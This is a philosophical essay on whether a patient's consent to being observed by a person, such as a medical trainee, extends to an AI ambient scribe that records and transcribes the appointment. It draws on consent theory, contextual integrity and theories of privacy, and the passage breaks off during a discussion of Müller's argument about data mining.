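# Does Consenting to Human Observation Imply Consenting to Machine Observation?

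## What counts as consenting to be watched?

People let others watch, hear and read them every day, as when a patient undresses for an examination, a teacher lets a colleague sit in on a class, or a writer hands a friend a draft. Cameras, microphones and software can now capture and store the same things, and can be used to draw conclusions about the people involved. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether permission for a human observer extends to these systems. On the parity view, a machine may observe and do whatever a permitted human observer may. Others hold that recording, storing and analyzing are separate acts that need their own permission.

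Suppose a doctor asks a patient, Ana, whether a medical student may sit in on her appointment, and she agrees. The clinic then adds an ambient scribe, an AI program that records the conversation and drafts a summary for the doctor to check, without asking her about it separately. During the appointment, Ana mentions that her brother drinks heavily. The student hears the remark and the program records it. Did Ana's consent to the student also cover the program?

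Current British guidance is stricter about the trainee than about the program. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, advises in its *Patient safety* guidance that the responsible clinician should obtain specific consent before a student sits in a consulting room. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, staff using a scribe for a patient's own care may rely on implied consent, provided that they tell the patient at the start and respect a refusal. The difference probably has more to do with purpose than with any view about machines, since the scribe is used for Ana's care and the student is there to learn. In California, by contrast, CTRC's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) recommends spoken consent at the start of the visit from the patient and any third parties present.

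### Consent as release from a duty

Consent, in the sense at issue, releases others from a duty they owe to the person consenting, making permissible what would otherwise wrong that person. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls this permissive consent. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, says that when X validly consents to Y's doing some act, X cancels a duty Y owed to X not to do it, and that this duty rests on a right of X's. If someone lets a friend practice hairdressing on them, the friend no longer wrongs them by touching their hair.

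The formula specifies who receives the permission and what act is permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that people consent to an act under a certain description. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer exam has not agreed to the same touch for some other reason. Likewise, Ana agreed that the trainee could sit and listen as part of medical training. If we replace the trainee with the clinic's software supplier, or "listen" with "record and transcribe", the formula alone doesn't establish that she gave permission or that she refused. The scope of consent is the set of actions it permits particular agents to take, and philosophers disagree about what determines it.

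Two of Healey's examples show that consent has limits even when its scope is clear. In the first, X lets Y eat her salad, but Y has promised Z not to eat it. X's consent removes only her own complaint, so Z can still object. By the same reasoning, Ana cannot cancel whatever the clinic owes her brother. In the second, a patient agrees to either of two operations. The surgeon still wrongs the patient by choosing the one the surgeon believes is much worse, because the surgeon still has a duty of care. Similarly, even if Ana fully agrees to a recording, the clinic could still wrong her by storing it carelessly.

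Consent has these effects only when it is valid. The usual conditions are that the person is informed, acts voluntarily and is competent to decide. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* adds that the person must intend to give consent and thereby to change what others may do.

Each condition can be met for the trainee but not for the program. Ana can see the trainee, but she may not know that a phone on the desk is recording. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* separates disclosure from comprehension, and a waiting-room poster can disclose the recording without ensuring that patients understand it. On voluntariness, NHS England tells staff to explain how an objection might affect care, for example through less time with the patient or less structured notes. That is honest, but it also tells patients they may lose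 something by refusing. CTRC asks for an easy opt-out without penalty. Competence matters equally for both observers, but a patient who can understand what it means for a student to sit in may not understand what happens to a recording afterward.

Intention causes the most trouble in practice, because patients often say nothing. The MDU, a UK body that advises doctors, describes a patient who complained that he had never given permission for a student to attend his consultation. The student had assumed that the consultant had asked him, and he had not objected at the time. The MDU's adviser thought the student should make his silence clear in her statement, and also suggested that she apologize. Dougherty lists as an open question whether a mental attitude is enough for consent or whether consent takes some outward behavior. Silence in a case like this is poor evidence of either. It is better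 evidence when patients have been clearly told and had a real chance to refuse, which is why NHS England ties implied consent to telling people. It does not think clinics can assume that patients know about a technology this new.

### Being permitted, being visible and publishing

Ana's yes was express permission to a particular observer. People also talk of "agreeing to be seen" when someone walks down a busy street, or when someone posts a message that anyone can read. The three situations have different moral structures, and the vocabulary of the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) helps to keep them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the definitions:

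- A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.
- A has a liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it.

Ana has a claim that strangers stay out of her consultation. By saying yes, she waives that claim against the trainee, who gains a liberty to be there. Hohfeld called this ability to change what people may or must do a power. A householder uses a similar power when inviting a neighbor in.

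Ana may not have consented to being watched in the street. If passersby have no duty to avert their eyes, they are free to look at her whether she likes it or not. In that case, she has given no permission that could extend to a camera operator. Whether the operator may film her, keep the film and search it depends on the operator's own duties, which the passerby's liberty to look does not settle. In the same way, the liberty to pick up a shell on a beach, the encyclopedia's example, does not settle whether a company may clear the beach with a digger.

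In a 1975 article on privacy, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson assumed that everyone has a right not to be looked at and waives it by going out in public, as Lever (2011) recounts in *Privacy, Private Property and Collective Property*. On that account, walking down the street involves something like consent. Pomona College's *Thomson on Privacy* (2018) describes a class that disagreed about this view. One student thought that looking at someone simply isn't wrong, so there is nothing to waive. Another found it natural that each person should decide whether others may look. The teacher, who wrote the account, leaned toward the first student but called it a draw.

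Even if Thomson was right, the waiver would not automatically cover cameras. Stanley Benn distinguished a passerby's chance glance from close watching or recording, even in a public place, and Lever borrows the distinction. She also discusses Thomson's claim that people who argue beside an open window have waived the right not to be overheard. Few would say that these people have also invited the neighbors in to read their books. Lever argues that what counts as waiving a right depends partly on how important the right is and on the harms it guards against. So a defender of street cameras who relies on Thomson still has to show that the waiver covers recording, while one who relies on the passerby's liberty has to show that the camera operator has a similar liberty. Talk of "consenting to be seen in public" blurs these two arguments.

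Publishing differs from both. If Ana writes a public post about living with an alcoholic brother, she acts deliberately, unlike when she walks to the shops, but she doesn't choose a particular observer, whereas with the trainee she did. Posting publicly makes it hard for her to complain that a stranger read the post, but it is much weaker evidence that she agreed to have it copied into a database. People can give up one right over their words and keep another, as Lever's account of J. D. Salinger's letters illustrates. Salinger could not stop Joyce Maynard from selling the letters he had written to her, but he persuaded a court that nobody should publish their contents without his permission.

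### What a machine does when it "watches"

The word "watching" is just as loose when applied to machines. *Peeping HALs* (Calo, 2010) describes AI as a substitute for people at various stages of surveillance, which allows surveillance on a scale that was impracticable before. Telephone surveillance once required one listener per call, but a computer with voice recognition can monitor thousands of calls at once. Calo also quotes Michael Froomkin, who divides privacy-destroying technologies into those that help people acquire raw data and those that help them process it. This report divides the process further, using "machine observation" to mean capture together with any automated recognition, storage, linking, inference or action that follows. The term is not meant to settle the dispute over whether a device observes anyone when no person looks at its output.

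*Capture* means taking in sound, images or text. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes a pilot in which clinicians confirmed consent with the patient and anyone else present, then pressed a button in a phone app and left it running. The trainee does the equivalent by listening.

*Recognition* turns sound into words and assigns the words to speakers. A human listener does this too, usually without effort, but software makes different mistakes. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, warns that misattributing speech can turn family history into the patient's own. The software could then record Ana's remark as her own drinking problem, in a note fluent enough that a busy doctor might miss the mistake.

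The trainee and the program differ most clearly in *storage*. The trainee will remember the gist for a while and may write something down, while the program produces an audio file or a full transcript, including asides that a doctor would have left out of the notes. Under NHS England's guidance, the clinic may delete both once a clinician has approved the summary. Until then they exist, and *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that someone could request them for a complaint or a malpractice case.

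*Linking and inference* means joining an observation to other records, or deriving a fact the person did not disclose from facts they did. The trainee can do some of this, for example by wondering whether drinking runs in Ana's family. An ordinary scribe may do less, since its job is to condense one conversation. But other software can later link a stored transcript to other records, which it cannot do with the trainee's fading memory.

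*Action* is whatever the observer does next. The trainee might ask a question or mention the brother to the doctor. The scribe drafts a note, and NHS England suggests telling patients that it makes no decisions about care. Other systems do more. Calo mentions software that flags a face that appears in several transit stations.

A human onlooker always captures and recognizes what happens, but can store, infer and act only within the limits of one person's memory and time. The parity view is most plausible for a program that captures and recognizes and then discards everything, such as live captions for a deaf patient. It needs a stronger argument for a system that keeps a searchable record.

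### Contextual integrity

Consent theory is about whether Ana released someone from a duty, whereas Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is about whether information flows as the norms of its setting require. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy. Patients lose no privacy when they tell doctors intimate things, because those flows are appropriate to health care.

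Nissenbaum says that a full description of an information flow specifies five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). Consent is one transmission principle, and others include confidentiality, legal compulsion, purchase and reciprocity. Some norms require a parent's consent rather than the subject's.

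Leaving out a parameter can make two different practices look identical. Nissenbaum argues that a street camera changes the transmission principle, because the people on film can no longer see who is looking at them. This is her reply to defenders of the camera, who may argue that any passerby could see the same people. She also does not consider ten people glancing into a shopping cart on ten occasions equivalent to one party recording and storing its contents.

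Ana's remark about her brother shows what changes when the clinic adds the program:

| Parameter | Trainee | Note-taking program |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana and her brother | Ana and her brother |
| Sender | Ana | Ana, and then the clinic if its supplier holds the data |
| Recipient | The trainee | The clinic's system, perhaps the supplier, and anyone who later obtains the transcript |
| Type of information | Family drinking, as the trainee recalls it | The same fact, with her exact words, her voice and any asides |
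| Transmission principle | Specific consent, in confidence, face to face | In England, notice and a chance to refuse; in California, spoken consent; in both, confidentiality |

The subjects stay the same. The recipient and the transmission principle clearly change, and the sender may too, depending on the clinic's contract. Whether the type of information changes is arguable. The topic is still a brother's drinking, but a recording of Ana's voice holds more information than a student's recollection. The type would clearly change if software inferred a condition she never mentioned. Nissenbaum argues that legitimately having the underlying data does not by itself make it appropriate to infer and share the new fact.

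A changed parameter doesn't by itself make a practice wrong. Nissenbaum presumes in favor of established norms, then compares the old and new practices by the interests they affect, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Critics may object that established norms often suit the powerful, and she grants that they could be right. For the scribe, the comparison could go either way. A doctor who isn't typing can attend to Ana. But patients who worry about where their words will go may lie to their doctors or stay away, and *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation* lists censored conversations among the risks of these tools. If the recording leads Ana to keep quiet about her brother, her doctor misses family history that the appointment was meant to bring out.

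The five parameters also omit how information is used. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Suppose the supplier properly receives Ana's recording to produce her note, and then trains a new product on it. The sender and recipient are the same, and there is no further transfer. NHS England's guidance on scribes does address use. It covers individual care only, excludes the training of new AI products, and tells clinics to make sure that suppliers use patient data only for the patient's care.

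## How far does a permission reach beyond what was agreed?

Someone who lends a friend a car has permitted errands but not a demolition derby. Bromwich (2023), in *The Scope of Consent*, uses this example to show that such limits are obvious in extreme cases and hard to pin down elsewhere. Ana's permission has unspoken limits too. She said yes to the trainee, and nobody asked her about the note-taking program. If she permitted the program, she did so by agreeing to something else, so the parity view needs an argument that gets from one to the other. The simplest version is a transfer argument:

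1. Ana consented to the trainee's observing her consultation.
2. The program observes the same consultation.
3. So Ana consented to the program's observing her consultation.

Premise 1 is true, though it leaves out that Ana agreed to the trainee as a learner. Premise 2 is true if "observes" means only that both take in the same sounds, the reading most favorable to the parity view. The problem is the step to the conclusion, because premise 2 is about what the program takes in, whereas Ana consented to something a particular person would do. Neil Manson points out in *The Scope of Consent* (a reference entry with the same title as Bromwich's article) that a woman who lets one person into her home doesn't thereby let in another.

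Consenting to one observer does not mean consenting to every other observer of the same thing, even when all the observers are people. When Ana agreed to the trainee, she did not also agree to the trainee's roommate. A defender of the argument could make a narrower claim, that consent to one observer extends to another if the two don't differ in any way that matters. The defender would then add that the program and the trainee don't differ in any such way. With these two premises the argument is valid, and whether it succeeds depends on which differences matter.

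The defender would also do better to start from Ana's permission for her doctor to listen and take notes for her own care, since the program does part of that job. A defender who starts from the trainee has to justify a change of purpose as well as a change of observer. With the doctor, the purpose stays the same, and the program seems more like the doctor's tool than a new observer. We still have to ask whether permission to take notes covers recording and transcribing.

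### Consent under a description

In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill classes consent with attitudes such as belief and hope, whose object is a proposition. If so, someone who consents to an act under one description doesn't automatically consent to it under another, even when the first description entails the second, because they may not see the connection. They also don't consent to consequences of the act that they don't know about.

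O'Neill's example comes from Alder Hey, an English hospital at the center of a scandal over the removal of human tissue. Some parents had consented to the removal of tissue but objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic, although organs consist of tissue and the hospital might have thought that consent to removing tissue covered them.

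Suppose Ana's clinic uses a program to record every appointment that a student attends. If Ana agrees to have a student there, she will be recorded, but she hasn't necessarily agreed to the recording, because she may not know about the practice. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, concludes from cases like this that people give informed and free consent to rather little, so consent can justify rather little. She was writing about genetic databases, where patients would have to understand how institutions store and protect the data as well as what the data show.

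Someone can agree to a thing under one true description and still not validly consent to it. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* discusses an example from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, in which Alice sleeps with a man she takes to be Robert Redford. In Dougherty's version, the man is an impersonator called Brian. Alice intends to sleep with the man in front of her, who is Brian, but if she also thinks of him as Redford, she has not validly consented to sex with Brian. Similarly, Ana may have accepted the phone on the desk as a phone the doctor had put down, without accepting it as a recorder. It would therefore not be enough for a clinic to say that she saw the phone and didn't mind it.

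Consent would be too narrow if it covered only the descriptions Ana had in mind. The trainee would need separate permission to listen while wearing a green sweater. O'Neill argues that wholly specific consent is impossible because anyone can always add detail to a description, and that very detailed forms encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. She proposes that clinicians give patients a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. With a scribe, that might mean a short explanation, a leaflet for those who want one, and a promise to stop on request. Withdrawal works better during the recording than after the note has entered Ana's file, much as O'Neill observes that a patient can't have an appendix put back. Her proposal is good advice on how to ask for consent, but it doesn't settle what Ana permitted when nobody asked her.

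### Permitting something without agreeing to it

Manson has an answer to the sweater problem. Suppose a patient lets a clinician take her blood, and she doesn't know the syringe is from Scotland. In Manson's view, she didn't agree to a Scottish syringe, because people can't agree to what they don't know about, but she did permit the clinician to use it.

Manson explains this by appealing to background norms. No norm forbids touching people with Scottish objects, but one forbids piercing their skin without permission. The patient therefore needs to know about the piercing and intend to allow it. She doesn't need to know anything else about the act unless it makes the act wrong in some further way. Manson thinks the explanation can't just be that she would have made the same decision had she known more, since people sometimes consent to things they would have refused with fuller knowledge,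 and their consent still counts.

He therefore separates the content of an act of consent from its normative scope. The content is what the person indicates that someone may do, and the normative scope is what actually becomes permissible. A man who signs away his motorbike under threat of death performs an act with clear content, but he makes nothing permissible. If a receptionist falsely told Ana that she would get no treatment unless she signed a recording form, her signature might have content but little or no scope. In the syringe case, by contrast, the scope includes an act that the patient could not have described in full. On Manson's account, the scope consists of otherwise prohibited actions, by the agents the person has in mind, that she intends to permit and has the power to permit.

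Whether the recording is like the Scottish syringe or more like a second needle depends on which rights Ana has. Dougherty mentions the philosopher Hallie Liberto's suggestion that people have only coarse-grained sexual rights, so that someone has a right not to have sex with another person but no separate right not to have sex with a person who has a headache. If Ana has only a broad right to keep outsiders from learning what she tells her doctor, a device that gives no outsider access to her words may need no separate permission. If she also has a right against anyone making a lasting copy of her words, the doctor has to ask. Two people could agree about how consent works and still disagree about the program because they disagree about which rights Ana has.

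Ana probably does have the further claim. If the trainee took a tape recorder out of her bag, most of us would expect her to ask first, even though she already has permission to listen. This is a problem for a defender who relies on the comparison with the trainee, because if she may not record without asking, parity alone doesn't allow the program to do so either. The defender would have to argue that a recording is just a more accurate version of memory or written notes.

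### Hearing aids, screen readers and interpreters

The parity view is much stronger when a machine helps a permitted person do the permitted thing. Suppose the trainee wears a hearing aid. It processes every word Ana says, and nobody asked her about it, but it would be strange for her to complain that she had permitted only an unaided ear. The trainee is still the one listening. The device gives her roughly what better hearing would, and it stores nothing. No duty to Ana concerns amplification itself, so it is like the origin of the syringe. Requiring the trainee to ask would also force her to disclose her hearing loss to every patient.

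Or suppose Ana writes down her family history and sends it to a blind doctor, who uses a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a screen. Without the program, the doctor might need an assistant to read the letter aloud, and the assistant would then learn about Ana's brother. Using the program exposes her history to fewer people, so objecting to machines in general would leave her worse off by her own standards.

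Replacing an interpreter with translation software is a harder case, because the software takes the place of someone Ana permitted. If it runs on the doctor's own computer and deletes her speech after translating it, her permission plausibly extends to it. She let the interpreter in so that she and the doctor could understand each other, and the software does the same job with one fewer listener. But if she had asked for a particular interpreter whom she has trusted for years, the replacement would fall outside what she permitted, even if the software translated well. A bad translation could also harm her, but that is a matter of the clinic's duty of care, not the scope of her consent.

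Ana's permission extends to each of these cases because the person she meant to inform is still the one who learns something, and learns no more than she allowed. Small changes can put a case outside her permission. A powerful hearing aid might let the trainee overhear what Ana whispers to her husband in the corridor, and translation software could send her speech to a company that keeps it. The same limits apply to people, since an interpreter who gossiped or took a recording home would also exceed her permission.

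Ana's scribe is an intermediate case. Its draft note goes to the doctor, who was going to write a note anyway, so her permission for note-taking supports the draft fairly well. It supports the audio and the transcript less strongly, particularly if a supplier holds them. The defender may reply that the program can't produce a draft without capturing her speech, so permission for the draft must include the capture. But O'Neill's point applies to means as well as consequences, because Ana can accept a typed note without knowing how it was made.

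The defender might also call Ana's consent broad. Manson agrees that all consent is broad in a sense. A customer who asks for five red apples lets the shopkeeper choose which five, and a person who gives tissue to a biobank, a store of samples for research, can permit studies that nobody has planned yet. Broad consent still has limits. The customer hasn't asked for green apples, and the donor's consent to research doesn't permit use by the police or insurance companies. Ana could permit "whatever the clinic uses to write its notes", which would cover next year's software but not the sale of her recording. But she would have to say something like that, and she doesn't do so by agreeing to a student.

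### Intention, communication and evidence

Manson treats the consenter's intentions as central. In his book *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) argues that certain evidence about how to interpret the consent determines its scope. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, sets out the three accounts Dougherty compares, using the example of a friend who is allowed to stay in someone's summer house and wonders whether the dog can come too.

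- On the intention account, the dog may come if the owner intends to release the friend from the duty not to bring it. Supporters value people's control over their own boundaries, and the owner has most control if making up her mind is enough.
- On the successful communication account, the owner must intend this and the friend must also understand that she does. Supporters argue that consent is meant to guide what other people do, which it can't do if it never reaches them.
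- On the evidential account, the dog may come if the available evidence sufficiently supports reading the owner's words or behavior as meant to cover the dog. The evidence must still support that reading after the friend has made any inquiries that she had a duty to make. It can include conventions, earlier conversations and what the friend knows about the owner, and more is needed when a mistake would be serious.

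Dougherty's case against requiring an intention rests largely on examples in which the person giving consent is mistaken. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" in the belief that the dog is a golden retriever, when it is a Labrador. The friend may surely bring the Labrador, even if the owner privately meant to keep Labradors out. Dougherty also objects to requiring successful communication, because a person who leaves a note lending someone a car would then not have consented until the other person read it. Dougherty argues that consent matters because the person who receives it can appeal to it to justify their conduct to the person who gave it, and takes this to favor evidence that both must reasonably accept over a thought that only one of them can know.

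When nobody mentions the program and Ana never thinks about it, all three accounts probably give the same answer. They come apart if we change the story a little:

| What happens | Intention | Successful communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentions the program, and Ana never thinks about it | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted, unless recording is so familiar that her yes would naturally include it |
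| Ana guesses that the phone is recording and silently decides to allow it | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted, since her only yes was about the trainee |
| The doctor asks whether a program may "record" the visit, and Ana says yes, thinking of typed notes | Not permitted | Not permitted | Permitted, unless the doctor had reason to check what she understood |
| Ana agrees on an online form, but the doctor starts recording without having seen it | Permitted | Not permitted until the doctor learns of it | Permitted |

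Philosophers disagree most sharply about Ana's silent decision. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude that need not be communicated. They could say that the clinic had Ana's consent, although it had no way of knowing. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, takes a middle position. On this view, full consent requires both the right state of mind in the person who gives it and sensitivity to that state of mind in the person who receives it. If the clinic would have recorded Ana whatever she thought, her consent is defective. It still has some of its usual effect, but the clinic may owe her an apology, or at least an explanation. This seems sensible, because the clinic had her consent only by luck.

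If the doctor spoke clearly, the misunderstanding over "record" supports Dougherty's view, because doctors can't know how a patient privately understands a word. But Dougherty also holds that nobody can consent by accident, and here Ana has accidentally permitted an audio recording by misunderstanding one word. Woodard points out this oddity and asks why people should control whether they consent but not what they consent to. Whether Ana knew enough for her consent to be valid is a separate question, and a doctor who said "make an audio recording" would avoid both problems.

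The unread form is a problem for the evidential account. Bromwich defends the requirement that the message get through. If a note lending someone a car falls behind a shelf, the borrower has no good reason to think she may take the car, and she can't justify taking it by citing a note she never saw. Similarly, a doctor who starts recording without checking the form didn't rely on Ana's permission. Dougherty could say that the doctor was careless but stayed within the permission. Most patients would probably agree on learning that the form had been in order, though they might still want a more careful doctor.

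Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, thinks Dougherty conflates two duties. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor can't be sure what she means. On Dougherty's principle, her consent doesn't cover the biopsy until the doctor learns more about how she speaks, and then it does, although she has done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa finds this strange. He thinks she may have consented all along, and that the doctor has a further duty to make sure. If she did consent, a doctor who skips the check treats her carelessly but doesn't assault her. If Ana mumbles when the doctor mentions the program, both philosophers would tell the doctor to ask again. They differ over whether a doctor who went ahead without asking would have violated Ana's right or only risked violating it.

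Ichikawa also imagines a doctor with a foreign degree who works among xenophobic patients. Any of them might intend to permit only doctors trained in their own country. Dougherty's principle seems to require the doctor to find out each patient's view before operating, and to imply that operating without doing so is an assault, even on a patient who has no such prejudice. By the same reasoning, if many local patients distrusted electronic devices, the trainee might have to ask each of them about the hearing aid, which seems wrong.

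Dougherty could reply that the patients' distrust isn't evidence that the trainee must reasonably accept as bearing on their consent. The verdict then depends on the word "reasonably". Bromwich's main complaint is that the principle yields few verdicts until we add our own intuitions about what is reasonable. Woodard likewise doubts that it can guide people who disagree. A clinic may say that any reasonable patient would treat a poster in the waiting room as notice, while a patient may say that nobody reads posters. Dougherty's principle identifies what they disagree about but doesn't settle who is right. I would still rather have a clinic ask what its evidence supports than guess at patients' private intentions, because it can improve the evidence.

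### Would Ana have said no?

A patient who discovers a recording may say, "I'd never have agreed if I'd known." In *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty defines a deal-breaker as a feature of an encounter that the person is opposed to consenting to an encounter with. In 2013 Dougherty argued that deception about any deal-breaker prevents valid consent, however trivial the feature seems to others. Ichikawa notes that Dougherty gives up this view in a later book.

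Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, recount an example from the earlier work. Dougherty loathes chihuahuas, and a friend who knows this asks to leave a Great Dane at Dougherty's house, then brings a chihuahua. Dougherty held that the deception made the consent invalid. Tilton and Ichikawa think the consent was valid but covered only a Great Dane.

Their diagnosis fits Ana better. Suppose the clinic falsely tells her that nothing in the room is recording, and she would have refused the trainee had she known. On the 2013 view, her consent to the trainee fails too, which seems unfair to a trainee who did only what Ana allowed. If Tilton and Ichikawa are right, we can say that her consent to the trainee stands and that the recording was something separate that she never agreed to.

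A clinic might object that Ana wouldn't have minded. Tilton and Ichikawa describe a man who agrees to use a condom and secretly removes it during sex. His partner later finds that she doesn't mind and would have agreed if he had asked. They think he still violated her consent, because what counts is what she agreed to, not what she would have agreed to. Ana's case differs in that she set no explicit condition about recording. Even so, surveys showing that most patients accept scribes could help a clinic decide what to offer, and might show what patients understand themselves to be agreeing to, but they can't substitute for consent that Ana never gave.

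The question "would she have refused?" may not have a single answer. In another of Tilton and Ichikawa's examples, Janet wouldn't sleep with a registered Republican. Ted is one, but only so he can vote for the most liberal candidate in Republican primaries, and Janet wouldn't object if she knew that too. Ana might refuse on hearing that an AI program is recording her, then agree on hearing that the clinic deletes the audio once her doctor has approved the note. Whether the program counts as a deal-breaker would depend on how much she was told. Dougherty treats the counterfactual question as only a rough guide and looks instead at the person's actual state of mind.

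But perhaps recording never crossed Ana's mind. Her permission would still have limits. Tilton and Ichikawa imagine a woman who agrees to sex with an impostor disguised as her husband, without ever wondering whether he might be someone else. They argue that she still consented to sex with her husband, not the impostor, because social conventions help to fix what people mean. When a patient agrees to let a student sit in, the student usually listens and perhaps makes a few notes. The patient's permission doesn't extend to audio recording just because she never thought about it. O'Neill warns more generally against reading consent into silence, since people who don't protest may not have noticed what is happening, or may fear the consequences of objecting.

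Manson suggests that people who want to depart from the shared background should say so. At present the clinic departs from it by adding a recorder, so the clinic should speak up. But if recording became as ordinary as typing, Ana would be the one with the unusual requirement, like a patient who has a phobia of Scottish objects and never mentions it. Manson reports that philosophers disagree about whether a clinician who uses a Scottish syringe on that patient wrongs them. Those who think consent is a state of mind say yes, though the clinician may be blameless, while those who think it requires an outward act say no. On the second view, as scribes spread, patients could gradually come to permit more by saying nothing, without ever having decided to. Clinics and their suppliers have much more influence than patients over how quickly that happens, which is a reason not to let them rely on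 what "everyone knows" about software they have just introduced.

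## If no person sees what a machine sees, has anyone been observed?

Suppose the clinic deletes the audio of Ana's appointment as soon as her doctor approves the note, and nobody ever plays it back. The clinic might argue that it never needed her permission to record, because the only people who heard her were the doctor and the trainee, and she had already let them in. Nobody asks patients to consent to the mirror above the sink, although it reflects everything they do. If the program is like the mirror, it does nothing that requires consent, so we don't need to ask whether her consent to the trainee extends to it.

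### The case for saying no

The American judge Richard Posner took this view in 2005, during a debate over whether the US National Security Agency could screen Americans' communications without court orders. *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (Müller, 2009) quotes his claim that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". According to *Schrödinger's Robot* (Kerr, 2019), Posner argued in 2008 that only a search by a person should raise legal questions, because search programs aren't sentient. Kerr reports that most lawyers and scholars who have considered the matter agree. Bruce Boyden, for example, argues that nobody "intercepts" a message under US wiretap law unless a person could become aware of its contents.

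Sentience seems the wrong test for whether an observer threatens privacy. Cats are sentient, and few people mind undressing in front of one. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, agree that a neighbor's cat is no threat to privacy and that the cat's owner might be. Their explanation is that people care how others perceive them and manage this by choosing what to reveal to whom. Ana may tell her doctor about her brother's drinking and say nothing to her boss. If the boss finds out anyway, she loses some control over how the boss sees her and her family. The cat can't attach the relevant meaning to what it sees, so it forms no view of anyone. Elliott and Soifer think the same is true of AI systems.

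Elliott and Soifer distinguish invading someone's privacy from harming them. They borrow Tony Doyle's example of a "perfect voyeur", who invades someone's privacy by watching her but never does anything harmful with what he learns. They say that an algorithm that uses someone's data to lower their credit rating may prevent them from getting a mortgage, but doesn't invade their privacy if no person looks at the data. Instead, it damages a security interest, meaning an interest in not being harmed by what others do with information.

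In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, Tokson also holds that people whose information reaches only automated systems suffer no "cognizable" loss of privacy, meaning none that the law should recognize. Posner uses this premise to justify machine searches, but Tokson uses it to support Fourth Amendment protection against police officers reading people's data. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party. Internet users give service providers almost everything they write and search for, though usually only equipment processes it. If they lose no privacy through that exposure, they still have privacy to lose when the police read the same data.

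Tokson also surveyed internet users and looked at evidence of their behavior. He found that they distinguish sharply between disclosing information to people and to automated systems, even though courts had begun to treat the two alike. This is evidence of what people think they are agreeing to when they use a machine. It is weaker evidence that machines don't reduce their privacy, since people may be relaxed about a machine because they assume that the information will stay in it.

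### Access and control

The disagreement partly reflects two theories of privacy. Under the control theory, people lose privacy when they lose control over information about themselves. Under the access theory, they lose it only when someone accesses that information. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, applies both theories to American and British intelligence agencies' bulk collection of internet and phone data, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The agencies invaded the privacy of whole populations if the control theory is right, but only that of the much smaller number of people whose data an analyst opened if the access theory is right.

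Macnish defends the access theory with a story about a diary. He leaves it in a coffee shop and comes back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. He panics, but the stranger explains that she saw him leave without it, kept it shut and made sure nobody else read it. He had no control over the diary for that half hour, yet it seems wrong to say he has less privacy than before.

Julie Inness, the control theory's most thorough defender, has a counterexample to the access theory. A man looks through a woman's bedroom window, and she hides under the bed so that he can't see her. The access theory seems to imply that he has only threatened her privacy. Inness thinks he has already invaded it, because the woman has had to hide in a place she ought to control. Macnish replies that the man invades a private space by looking into the bedroom. He has only threatened the privacy of information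 about her, though a threat can be wrong too.

The two theories differ on when Ana loses privacy. On the control theory, if the clinic recorded her without asking, she lost privacy when the recording began, even if the clinic deleted it an hour later. On the access theory, she loses privacy only if someone who wasn't in the room accesses what she said. But the diary is a poor model for the scribe, because the diary stays closed. The program turns Ana's speech into text, picks out what matters and writes it up, which looks a lot like reading. Macnish later resolved this problem by adding that whoever accesses the information must be able to understand it. With that condition, a system that understands nothing can't reduce anyone's privacy by itself.

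It doesn't follow that the clinic may record without asking. Macnish himself thinks that seizing control of someone's information can harm them more than reading it would, because it leaves them vulnerable and raises the risk that someone will read the information later. They usually can't find out whether anyone has, so it is prudent to act as if someone had. Ana might therefore start leaving things out at her next appointment, even though no stranger had heard what she said.

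Mainz (2021), in *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer*, distinguishes having privacy from having a right to it. He accepts an access theory of privacy, on which Ana has privacy to the extent that others lack certain kinds of access to her personal information. But he ties the right to privacy to what he calls negative control, roughly the ability to keep others from getting access. A clinic that took this ability away could violate Ana's right without reducing her privacy.

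A clinician needs Ana's permission to take her blood even if nobody ever tests the sample, so the duty to get her consent can't depend on anyone learning something from it. Whichever theory of privacy is correct, Posner's side would still have to show that Ana has no claim against the keeping of a lasting copy of her words.

### Müller's dilemma

Müller tries to answer Posner without choosing a view about machine minds. His target is data mining, the use of software to find patterns that the data were never organized to show. The argument runs as follows:

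1. Data-mining software systematically analyzes people's data.
2. A machine that analyzes data either understands them or doesn't.
3. If it understands them, it has breached privacy.
4. If it doesn't understand them, a human being has to complete the analysis, so there is still a breach of privacy.
5. So data mining breaches privacy.

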